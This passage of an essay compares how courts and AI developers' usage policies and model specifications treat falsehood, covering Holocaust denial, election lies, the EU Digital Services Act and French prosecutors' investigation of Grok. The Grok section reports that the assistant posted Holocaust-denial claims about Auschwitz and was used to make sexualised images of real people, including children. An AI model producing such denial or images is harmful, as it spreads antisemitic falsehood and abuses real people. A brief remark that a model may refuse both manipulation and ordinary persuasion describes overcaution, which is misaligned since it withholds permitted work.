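The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled out the procedure itself. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), Polish courts had used summary proceedings against a local journalist over untrue statements about a candidate. This time the Court found no violation, because the Polish courts had struck a fair balance. Law and Pluralism's summary of the judgment notes that the Court stressed free debate before a vote but also the need to protect elections from false information that could influence the result.

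The American decisions on Minnesota's and Ohio's election laws went further by striking down the statutes themselves. The Strasbourg court usually judges what a state did to one person, so a state that loses can keep its law and apply it more carefully. This approach suits countries that want some remedy against election lies. But a candidate silenced two days before the vote gains little from winning in Strasbourg years later, and the same problem of delay worried the American judges.

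### Denial of atrocities

Holocaust denial gets almost no protection from the Convention because Article 17 bars anyone from using a Convention right to engage in activity "aimed at the destruction" of the rights of others. The drafters, writing soon after the Second World War, had in mind totalitarian movements that use democratic freedoms to abolish them.

The Court can apply Article 17 in two ways. Under the stricter approach, it decides at the outset that the speech falls outside Article 10 and rejects the complaint without applying the three-part test, so it does not consider whether the penalty was proportionate. Under the milder approach, it applies the test but counts the speech's hostility to Convention values heavily against the speaker.

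*Garaudy v. France* (2003) is the standard example of the stricter use. The French philosopher Roger Garaudy published a book disputing the Nazi genocide of the Jews, and French courts gave him suspended prison sentences and fines. The Strasbourg court declared his complaint inadmissible. It held that denying clearly established facts such as the Holocaust was not historical research, and that the aim of such denial was to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse its victims of falsifying history.

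In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights took the milder approach of examining the whole speech and the sentence before ruling on the Article 10 complaint. Udo Pastörs, a far-right member of a German state parliament, had referred to "the so-called Holocaust" in a speech there the day after Holocaust Remembrance Day. German courts convicted him of defamation and of violating the memory of the dead, and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months. The European Court concluded that he had knowingly stated untruths in order to defame Jews. It rejected his complaint even though he was speaking as an elected member in parliament, where political speech normally has its strongest protection.

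The same court protected a different denial in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, told audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie". He denied that the massacres and deportations in the Ottoman Empire amounted to genocide, but did not dispute that they had taken place. Swiss courts convicted and fined him. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, held by ten votes to seven that this violated Article 10. It found that the statements did not call for hatred or violence, that there was no serious tension between Turks and Armenians in Switzerland, and that the events had happened ninety years earlier in another country. The judges also declined to apply Article 17.

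The Grand Chamber said that Holocaust denial differs because punishing it is justified less by its falsity than by what it implies. In countries that lived through Nazi rule, the Court regards such denial as antisemitic and hostile to democracy, even when its author presents it as impartial research. Critics object that this leaves the descendants of Armenian victims with less protection than those of Jewish victims. The Court's answer is that the danger of a statement depends on where and when someone makes it. This is plausible for Switzerland but may be harder to defend now that a post can reach every country at once.

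The United Nations Human Rights Committee is stricter with states than the European Court of Human Rights. In 1996 it accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial, but in its 2011 general comment it wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state can therefore comply with the European court's case law and still breach the Covenant as the committee interprets it, even though the Covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights use nearly the same words.

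### Three national laws

Germany's Constitutional Court gave the clearest European statement on falsehood itself in April 1994. The far-right National Democratic Party had planned a meeting in Munich with David Irving, a British writer who denied the Holocaust. The city allowed the meeting on condition that the organisers prevent any denial of the Nazi persecution of the Jews. The party challenged the condition and lost. The court reasoned that Article 5 of the German constitution protects opinions, and protects factual claims because people need facts to form opinions. A claim that the speaker knows to be untrue, or that has been proved untrue, cannot serve that purpose, so Article 5 does not protect it. As safeguards, the court added that a statement counts entirely as opinion if fact and opinion cannot be separated without distorting its meaning, and that courts must not demand so much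 proof that people become afraid to speak.

Three months earlier, the same court had protected a book denying that Germany was to blame for the Second World War, because blame for a war is a matter of judgment.

Article 5 does not protect the organiser's inflated crowd figure, whereas in the United States *Alvarez* probably gives it some protection. The claim is still lawful in Germany, because no statute punishes such a boast, but the German legislature has more room to prohibit it than Congress has. It prohibited Holocaust denial later in 1994. Section 130(3) of the Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine for publicly denying, approving of or playing down Nazi genocide in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. Prosecutors do not have to show that a disturbance happened.

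France's December 2018 law on the manipulation of information deals with elections and does not punish speakers. In the three months before a national vote, a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with an interest can ask a judge in Paris to stop the online spread of inaccurate or misleading claims likely to distort the result. The judge must rule within 48 hours. The spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated, as with paid promotion or networks of fake accounts. France's Constitutional Council narrowed the law further before it took effect. The falsity must be obvious and objectively demonstrable, the risk to the vote must also be obvious, and the law does not cover opinions, parody, partial inaccuracies or simple exaggeration.

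These conditions leave the judge with little to prohibit. In the first case, in May 2019, two left-wing politicians asked for the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. Protesters had in fact entered its grounds, apparently to escape tear gas. The judges refused the request because they found the tweet exaggerated but not baseless and had no evidence of automated spread.

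The United Kingdom has a false-communications offence that applies to any subject. Under section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it is an offence to send a message containing information the sender knows to be false, if the sender intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and has no reasonable excuse. Recognised news publishers and broadcasters are exempt. The offence replaced an older one that covered false messages sent to cause annoyance or inconvenience.

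During the riots of August 2024, Dimitrie Stoica livestreamed himself on TikTok in Derby, pretending to run for his life from rioters who were not there. He said it was a joke, but he pleaded guilty under the section and went to prison for three months. Police also arrested a businesswoman who had shared a false name for the man behind the Southport stabbings, but dropped the case for lack of evidence. The section does not cover false rumours shared in good faith, however much damage they do.

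| Rule | State of mind | Harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American libel law, for a public official | Knowledge of falsity, or recklessness | Damage to the official's reputation | Damages |
| American Stolen Valor Act of 2013 | Fraudulent claim, with intent to gain a tangible benefit | Nobody need suffer a loss | Up to a year in prison |
| German Criminal Code, section 130(3) | Intent to deny; sincere belief is no defence | The statement must be suited to disturbing the peace | Up to five years in prison |
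| French election law of 2018 | Deliberate spread, by artificial or automated means | Obvious risk of distorting the vote | An order to stop the spread |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 179 | Knowledge of falsity, and intent to harm | Intended harm is enough | Prison or a fine |

Section 179 comes closest to American thinking on fault, and in one respect it requires more than *Sullivan*, because recklessness is not enough. It resembles the narrower kind of statute that Breyer recommended in *Alvarez*, though an American court might well find "non-trivial psychological harm" too loose. Germany's denial offence is furthest from the American approach because it covers people who believe what they say, and convinced deniers have gone to prison under it.

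English and American libel law also differ on the burden of proof. English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and requires the defendant to prove it true. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule for the press in *Hepps*. In *McVicar v. United Kingdom* (2002), a journalist who had accused a sprinter of doping argued that the burden violated Article 10, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. A press defendant without records or witnesses can therefore lose in England but win in the United States over the same article.

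### The Digital Services Act

European Union law also covers falsehoods that no national law punishes, by regulating large services instead of speakers. The Digital Services Act relies on other EU law and national law to define illegal content. But it places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them as "very large".

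Article 34 requires these services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning and use. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. Lawful falsehoods can contribute to all of these effects. Article 35 requires the services to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, such as changing their ranking algorithms or terms of use. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

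Suppose thousands of fake accounts post that a town's polling station has run out of ballots. Even where no law forbids the posts, a very large platform must consider whether its recommendation system spreads such campaigns, and respond proportionately if it does. It need not delete any particular post. Defenders of the Act rely on this distinction between managing a system and censoring a statement. Its critics, including Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, think the distinction means little in practice, because deleting too much is the easiest way for a company to satisfy a regulator. They have some grounds for concern, since the Act does not define "civic discourse". But the Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for leaving false posts online.

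The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary industry code and became part of the Act's framework in July 2025. Signatories promise, among other things, to keep advertising money from those who spread disinformation, to act against fake accounts and to work with fact-checkers. Auditors check whether they keep these promises. Signing is still voluntary, and X left the earlier version in 2023. But the Commission treats the code as a benchmark for Article 35, so a large service that doesn't sign needs another way to show that it handles the risk.

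For years it was unclear whether these rules applied to assistants, which generate answers instead of hosting other people's posts. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. As of early December 2026, one assistant has its own designation, and its systemic-risk duties have not started.

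The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search, so how much of ChatGPT it covers is disputed. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for, where misinformation may well come up, might not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think Article 34 may also cover the chat function, because it extends to a service's "related systems". Even if it does not, they argue, the risk assessment has to consider how the underlying model selects and ranks information. Their reading seems more workable because users move between searching and chatting within a single conversation, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled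 the point.

The Commission's other option was the label "platform", the category for social media. Stan points out that platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's content.

An assistant can also come under the Act through a larger service. Grok, xAI's assistant, is built into the social network X, a designated platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, and argues that it should have because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is investigating, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the Act against plainly illegal images, it will struggle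 even more with contested risks such as disinformation.

### The French investigation of Grok

In November 2025 Grok posted in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus. The French human rights and anti-racism groups LDH and SOS Racisme announced a complaint in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), which quotes the post's further claims that the ventilation suited disinfection better than mass executions and that the cyanide residues were tiny. Holocaust deniers have long made these arguments. PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* reports that Grok reversed itself in later posts.

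In the United States, the post is lawful but false speech. It defames no identifiable person and takes nobody's money. After *Alvarez*, the government could not punish it just for being false, and even the dissenters in that case did not want the state to police falsehoods about history. In France, a 1990 law makes it a crime to dispute the Nazi crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal judged, punishable by up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. After *Garaudy*, a person convicted for writing the same post could not expect the European Court of Human Rights to protect them.

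The harder question in France is who committed the offence. The 1990 law was written for human authors, but a model generated this text, and its makers may not have intended or foreseen it. Prosecutors would probably have to tie the post to something people did, such as how they configured Grok or how they responded once they knew of the post. When prosecutors took up the case, they told the news agency AFP they would analyse how the AI functions, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

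They added the post to an existing investigation of X. According to the Paris prosecutor's office (2025), that investigation began after a member of parliament and a senior official reported in January 2025 that X's algorithm might be aiding foreign interference. On February 3, 2026, police searched X's offices in Paris. The suspected offences that the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed at the time included disputing crimes against humanity and complicity in distributing sexual images of children. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not appear for questioning on April 20.

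On May 6 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. It still covers the denial of crimes against humanity, Newsday reports. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. The judges can do this by warrant if the suspects don't appear, and it comes before any decision on a trial. Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the case politically motivated.

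The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August 2026. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section in Paris, was then calling for them to do so in a book due out on September 2. No court has yet ruled on whether a company or its managers can be guilty of Holocaust denial because of what an AI assistant wrote.

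## What company rules say about falsehood, compared with the legal tests

A prosecutor who charges someone with Holocaust denial must prove each element of the offence. Company usage policies rarely set out such elements. They name a kind of conduct, such as "deceit" or "disinformation", and usually don't specify whether the user must know that a statement is false, how false it must be, or whether it must harm anyone.

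### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI has no general ban on false statements. It forbids "defamation" alongside threats and harassment. It separately forbids using its services "to manipulate or deceive people", with examples that include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", election interference, and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). The revision of November 20, 2026 did not change these clauses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on other subjects, such as child safety, national security and the use of OpenAI's models to train competing ones.

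OpenAI's rule used to be broader. Its January 2024 policies barred developers from intentionally deceiving others by generating or promoting "disinformation, misinformation, or false online engagement". OpenAI removed those words in October 2025, when it replaced separate rules for its various services with a single list. It therefore no longer belongs with the large majority of developers in Klyman's survey that banned misinformation or disinformation by name. The October 2025 text already banned defamation.

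In law, "defamation" means a damaging false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else. But the exact conditions vary by country, and OpenAI doesn't choose one country's version. American and English libel law differ on fault and proof, so a post repeating an unchecked rumour that the mayor takes bribes could be lawful in Ohio and actionable in London, and the policy applies in both places.

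"Deceit" has a legal meaning and an everyday one. In English and American law, it is a civil wrong in which someone knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement to get another person to act on it, and that person does so and suffers a loss. The post about 10,000 people at the harvest parade is deceit in the everyday sense, but not in the legal sense, because no reader loses anything. An honest mistake isn't deceit in either sense. The everyday meaning fits OpenAI's phrase "deceive people" better, and if that is what OpenAI means, it prohibits most deliberate lies to the public even though it has no rule on falsehood.

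### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic organises its rules by subject. Under the heading "Do Not Create or Spread Disinformation", it prohibits deceptive or misleading information about people, groups, organisations, events, laws, regulations and official procedures. It also prohibits "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues" and conspiratorial narratives "meant to target" a group or individual. A section on democratic processes covers false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies, voting procedures and election security.

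None of these clauses requires harm or a victim. Anthropic's introduction describes preventing "real-world harm" as the purpose of the policy, but a user can break the rule on events without harming anyone. L. B. Sullivan lost his case partly because the advertisement was not clearly about him, whereas a rule covering "events" and "policies" applies even to statements about no particular person. Such a rule clearly covers a false claim about what a school tax would pay for, the kind of claim the Eighth Circuit left to opposing campaigners to answer when it struck down Minnesota's law.

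The clauses don't mention materiality either, though the word "misleading" excludes some trivial errors. Reporting 10,000 people when 9,400 came is unlikely to give readers a wrong idea of the parade. The word "false" in the health and science item doesn't exclude such errors. A school handout that gives the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin contains false information related to science, so read literally, the policy prohibits it, although Anthropic would probably not suspend anyone for this.

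"Misleading" also covers some true statements. The politician in *Thompson* mentioned only one of his three loans and may have broken no law, but Anthropic's wording is more likely to prohibit a user from asking Claude to draft a similar message to the bank.

### Other developers

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, includes the user's intent in some of its rules on falsehood. It bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes and about harmful health practices when the user makes them "in order to deceive". Its rules on impersonation and on false claims of expertise use the same words. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This loosely resembles the balancing that European courts do.

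Google uses a different test for the Gemini app's own answers. Under its guidelines, Gemini should not produce factual inaccuracies that could cause significant real-world harm to someone's health, safety or finances. This makes sense because a user can set out to deceive, whereas an assistant that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has usually just made an error, which should be judged by how badly it could hurt someone.

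Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in April 2025, lists disinformation, defamatory content and fake reviews as ways to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", so every item in the list depends on intent. xAI's policy of January 2025 is much shorter. It mostly requires users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the product's guardrails, so a lawful and harmless lie would probably not break it.

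The French developer Mistral has usage rules for the services it runs. But it has released many models, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no conditions about what users may write. Someone who runs that model on their own computer must still obey the law, but has no contractual rule on falsehood.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that barred users from spreading "verifiably false information" if they did so "with the purpose of harming others". The wording comes from a family of "responsible AI" licences that researchers began using in 2022. The ban covers only provable falsehoods spread with a harmful purpose, so it is closer to an ordinary criminal statute than the other clauses are, and it closely resembles section 179 of Britain's Online Safety Act. But DeepSeek released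 its next major model, R1, under the MIT licence, which has no such condition. The services DeepSeek runs in China must follow the state's rules on false and harmful information regardless of its licences.

The table compares the main clauses with American libel law.

| Rule | Must the statement be false? | State of mind | Harm | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American libel law | Yes, in a way that matters | Usually at least negligence; actual malice for officials and public figures | Damage to reputation | An identifiable person or organisation |
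| OpenAI, defamation | Yes, if the word has its legal meaning | Depends on whose law applies | Damage to reputation, on the legal meaning | An identifiable person or organisation |
| OpenAI, deceit | Yes, or at least misleading | Intent, implied by the word | None on the everyday meaning | Anyone |
| OpenAI, scaled campaign messaging | No | None | None | A candidate, party or ballot measure |
| Anthropic, people and events | Misleading is enough | Unclear | None | Almost any subject |
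| Anthropic, health and science | False or misleading | None stated | None | A field of knowledge |
| Anthropic, elections | False or misleading | None stated | None | Candidates, parties, policies, voting |
| Google, government and health | Misleading is enough | "In order to deceive" | Only for health, where the practice must be harmful | Public processes and health |
| Meta, disinformation (Llama 4) | Yes, on the usual definition | Intent | None | Anyone |
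| DeepSeek, V3 licence of 2024 | Yes, verifiably | Purpose of harming others | Intended harm is enough | Other people |

Companies drop the harm element most often. Most keep some version of fault, but Anthropic's policy is hard to classify because the answer depends on how much weight to give a heading.

### Whether "deceptive" and "disinformation" require intent

Disinformation normally implies an intent to deceive, so if Anthropic's heading controls everything beneath it, a user who is honestly mistaken has not broken any of that section's rules. The policy's history lends some support to this reading, because the heading used the word "misinformation" in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic presumably had a reason for changing it.

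The individual items, by contrast, suggest that the policy doesn't require an intent to deceive. Each one describes something that counts as disinformation, and the item on health requires only that the information be false or misleading. Anthropic states a purpose when it wants to require one. Its impersonation clause applies to fake personas created "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but the clause on people and events has no comparable phrase. The word "deceptive" doesn't necessarily imply intent either, since in American consumer law an advertisement can be deceptive even if the advertiser believed it was true.

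Suppose the parade's organiser misreads 800 as 8,000 and asks Claude for a press release. She has done nothing wrong if the policy's heading governs the items under it, but if each item stands alone, she has created misleading information about an event. The same goes for someone who sincerely believes that a herb cures migraine and wants a leaflet saying so. Sincerity is no defence if the items stand alone, just as it is none to Germany's offence of Holocaust denial.

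I think the milder reading is better for people and events, since the word "disinformation" would otherwise add nothing. It is harder to defend for health, because the drafters wrote "false" there and a sincere mistake can do as much damage as a lie. American and German courts generally resolve real doubt about standard contract terms against the company that wrote them, which would help a user who sued over a lost account. But Anthropic decides first, and few people are likely to sue over a suspended chatbot account.

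### Limits on speech that may be true

Some company rules restrict political speech whether or not it is accurate. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The rule applies to every user, not only to official campaigns.

A candidate may use ChatGPT to edit a speech she will deliver, brainstorm slogans, summarise polls or organise her budget. She may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls, or to work out which voters should get which message. If she voted against a tax rise and uses ChatGPT to write messages telling 3,000 supporters so, adapted to their neighbourhoods, she breaks the rule even if every word is true and a person checks each message before it goes out.

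The rule is less clear for a private citizen who wants a single post supporting the new library. OpenAI's list of prohibited examples includes "posts" and "comments", but the definition requires scale, and one post isn't scaled messaging in any normal sense. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. The library post is acceptable under that test.

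An American legislature could not enact this rule for human campaigners, because advocacy about candidates and ballot measures is the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", a reason that has no equivalent in defamation law. The closest legal parallel is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. It restricts the use of personal data to target online political advertisements, whether or not they are true.

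In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) made a related commitment not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or the use of its models to erode participation in civic processes. The early 2025 edition, which Mowshowitz summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, already included a ban on facilitating the "targeted manipulation of political views" among the top-level rules, which neither users nor developers can switch off. Under the 2025 text, the assistant could write a general argument for paid family leave but not one designed to work on mothers in Texas with several children, even if both used the same facts. OpenAI replaced the whole document on October 29, 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's highest-level commitments, which it calls red-line principles, are unchanged.

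Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. Politicians have always talked about pensions to older audiences and about tuition fees to students. A rule against exploiting a group's weaknesses is easy to defend, but a model given only a request for "a version for retired nurses" cannot easily distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and may refuse both.

Anthropic does not restrict truthful campaign messages as such, but it does restrict deception about who is sending them. It prohibits fake accounts and organisations that mislead people about how widely a view is held, and hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence the public. It also bans planting content across supposedly independent websites so that search engines and AI systems will repeat it. In all of these cases, the content can be accurate even though its apparent origin is false.

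American law is more tolerant of this. Margaret McIntyre wrote and handed out leaflets against a school tax, signing some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name, but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected her anonymity. If she asked Claude for the leaflet today, the plural signature might count as misleading people about how many others shared her view.

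### How Anthropic's election rules changed

Anthropic used to be stricter about campaigning than OpenAI is now. Its 2024 policy banned people from using Claude to promote a candidate, party or political position, or to lobby officials. A councillor was therefore not allowed to use Claude to write a leaflet listing her achievements, even if it was accurate.

The company announced a narrower rule in August 2025, effective that September. It said it had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content might affect democratic processes, and that users had since complained that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule allowed ordinary political advocacy but prohibited false or misleading political information, fake political movements, hidden automation, attempts to suppress turnout, and the use of personal data to target individual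 voters.

The current section on democratic processes keeps most of this but no longer mentions voter targeting. Instead, it explicitly bars users from creating material that "falsely" appears to come from a candidate, an election authority or a news outlet. The rules on fake movements have their own section, which also covers commercial deception such as fake reviews.

Over two years, Anthropic has moved from banning a type of speech to banning falsehood and disguise within it, while OpenAI has kept a limit based on volume and method. The two policies now lead to opposite results in some simple cases. Anthropic's policy allows the councillor's truthful email to 3,000 voters, but OpenAI's prohibits it. If a resident posts a careless and wrong claim about what the school tax would fund, Anthropic's election clause, read literally, covers it. OpenAI's policy probably doesn't, because the resident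 isn't deceiving anyone on purpose or campaigning at scale.

Anthropic's present approach is closer to the law in that it depends on whether a statement is true, but it goes well beyond what American courts have allowed governments to do. As worded, Anthropic's clause lacks even the requirement of knowledge or recklessness that Minnesota's law had.

### The assistant's own honesty

The behaviour documents set rules for what an assistant may assert in its own voice. These rules are stricter than the law in some respects and looser in others.

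TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an early 2025 edition of the Model Spec: "Do not lie, either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context." The law seldom requires people to volunteer context unless they have a special duty, as a seller or trustee may. The word "important" serves as a materiality test, which the usage policies lack.

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Honesty and transparency is one of the edition's five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach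 questions objectively, and it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An earlier revision, dated August 18, 2026, had already added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's release notes.

These rules are also stricter about carelessness than the law is. Under American libel law, a speaker is not liable for a careless mistake about a public figure, but the Model Spec asks the model to express any doubts it has about an answer.

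However, honesty was only a default in the October 2025 edition. Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override user-level principles in the new edition. He also notes that the fixed rules at the top now put more emphasis on the rules against exposing private information and "violating applicable laws". OpenAI ranks obeying the law above honesty in this respect, since users and developers can set aside some of the model's other duties but can't permit it to break the law.

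Harm minimisation, another of the five values, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. This resembles the negligence standard in libel law, because both depend on what a careful person would have expected. A user who announces a plan to mislead vendors makes that consequence foreseeable, while one who requests the same sentence without comment does not.

Anthropic sets a stricter rule for the model's own statements. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with. This includes white lies and false impressions created by selective but accurate statements. Honesty isn't one of the document's absolute rules, but Anthropic describes it as close to one.

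The two companies differ over assistants that work under another name. OpenAI's example assistant, "Fred", may pretend not to know what model it runs on, which would be a problem under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic lets a business give Claude a different name and tell it not to reveal which company's model is underneath. Claude can then decline to answer, but it should not directly deny being Claude.

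The constitution applies these standards only to sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude puts forward as true. If a user asks for a one-sided essay, a list of counterarguments or a villain's speech, both the user and Claude know that the text does not express Claude's view, so writing it is not a lie. The constitution treats whether Claude should help as a separate question about harm. Relevant factors include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them.

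In the parade example, Claude may not tell a user who missed the event that ten thousand people came when it knows the figure was eight hundred. If the organiser asks for a post containing the false number, Claude's own honesty is not at stake. The constitution gives Claude little reason to refuse, because the likely harm is small and she could easily write the sentence herself. But the usage policy prohibits her from creating misleading information about events, so she can break Anthropic's contract with text that the constitution might well allow Claude to write.

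The documents are compatible because a company can forbid a use without asking its model to detect every instance of it. OpenAI takes the same approach. But a user who receives the text could reasonably assume that the company doesn't object to it.

### Five requests compared

The next table applies American law, German law and the two usage policies to five requests. Unless otherwise noted, the user knows the result is false and plans to publish it. The policy columns are interpretations of the published wording, since neither company has ruled on these examples.

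| Request | American law | German law | OpenAI's policy (reading) | Anthropic's policy (reading) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented medal on a dating profile | Lawful | Lawful as a written claim | Prohibited if "deceit" has its everyday meaning | Prohibited as misleading information about a person |
| A false voting date | Depends largely on state law | A crime, including the attempt | Prohibited | Prohibited |
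| A Holocaust-denial essay | Lawful | Usually a crime once public | Unclear in the US; prohibited where it is illegal | Prohibited |
| A false conviction pinned on a neighbour | Libel | A crime, and grounds for a civil suit | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A fake cancer cure | Unlawful in advertising; largely lawful otherwise | Unlawful in advertising; largely lawful otherwise | Prohibited if the user knows it is false | Prohibited even if the user believes it |

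*Alvarez* protects the false claim to a medal in the dating profile, and the 2013 Act does not reach it unless the user wants money, property or some other tangible benefit. A date probably does not count as a tangible benefit, but a loan from that person would. In Germany, wearing a decoration without being entitled to it is an administrative offence, so a profile photograph of the user wearing the medal could break the law even though a written claim would not. Both companies' rules appear to be stricter than either country's law. Anthropic's clause covers information about "a person" without excluding the user, and the user certainly means to deceive the reader of the profile.

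Suppose a user wants a post telling supporters of the other party to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday. The Supreme Court's remark in *Mansky* suggests that states may prohibit this, and some do. Federal prosecutors have fewer options, because the conspiracy law they used against Douglass Mackey does not apply to someone acting alone. In Germany, section 108a of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to deceive people into not voting when they meant to vote, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

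The company rules and the law largely agree here. OpenAI's terms "election interference" and "demobilization" cover the post, and Anthropic's rules name both voting procedures and turnout. The rules and the law may differ over a volunteer who types the wrong date by mistake. The German offence requires deception, and "demobilization" suggests a purpose, but Anthropic's clause on voting procedures applies to false information regardless of intent.

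American and German law differ most on the denial essay. An American can publish it freely, while a German who publishes it will usually commit the offence in section 130(3). But asking an assistant for a private draft is not yet a public denial.

Several clauses in Anthropic's policy cover the essay. It is misleading information about an event and promotes a conspiratorial narrative aimed at Jews, and the policy separately bans promoting hateful behaviour. OpenAI's policy has no obvious counterpart. Its clause on hate concerns violence, and a convinced denier isn't practising deceit, which requires knowing that the claim is false. The ban on "illicit activities" would cover the essay for a user in Germany, but for one in Texas the policy's wording leaves real doubt, and the outcome probably depends on the model's training.

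Both companies would probably allow a museum to request a sample of denial literature for an exhibition. The museum isn't trying to mislead anybody, and the exhibition label tells visitors what they are reading.

Falsely stating that a named neighbour has a conviction for burglary is a typical libel, and the user's knowledge that the statement is false satisfies any standard of fault. In Germany, knowingly spreading a false, defamatory claim about someone is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if done publicly. Under a related provision, even a person who believed the claim can be convicted if it cannot be proved true, which is the opposite of the rule in *Hepps*.

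Both companies' rules cover the post, but in different words. OpenAI bans defamation by name. Anthropic doesn't use that term, but its clause on misleading information about a person covers the post, as do its rules against harassment and breaking local law.

A seller who advertises apricot kernels as a cure for cancer breaks American consumer law, even if the seller believes they work. German law generally forbids advertising medicines to the public as a treatment for cancer, even when the claim is accurate.

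Someone with nothing to sell has more legal protection. American courts are reluctant to impose liability for bad information in books, for example. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the contents. A blogger who sincerely recommends the kernels would very likely be safe from liability too, and *Alvarez* makes it hard to punish even one who is lying, unless the state can identify a specific harm.

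OpenAI's policy roughly follows the distinction between the liar and the believer, because fraud and deceit both depend on what the user knows. Anthropic's policy covers the blogger's leaflet whatever the blogger thinks, because the leaflet contains false medical information. A good argument for Anthropic's rule here is that a patient who gives up chemotherapy for apricot kernels is in the same danger whether the author was lying or sincere. But the rule also covers people who dissent from medical opinion in good faith, some of whom will turn out to be right, and it leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as false.

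## How law and company rules recognise opinion and satire

A columnist who calls the mayor a crook may be accusing her of taking bribes or only expressing dislike of her parking charges. American courts ask whether an ordinary reader, seeing the words in their setting, would take them as asserting a fact. This reasonable-reader test protects opinion, insult and satire. Under it, a plaintiff can't win by finding one gullible person who believed a joke. A writer who privately meant a statement as a joke can still be held liable if readers had no way to tell.

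### Hyperbole, parody and "I think"

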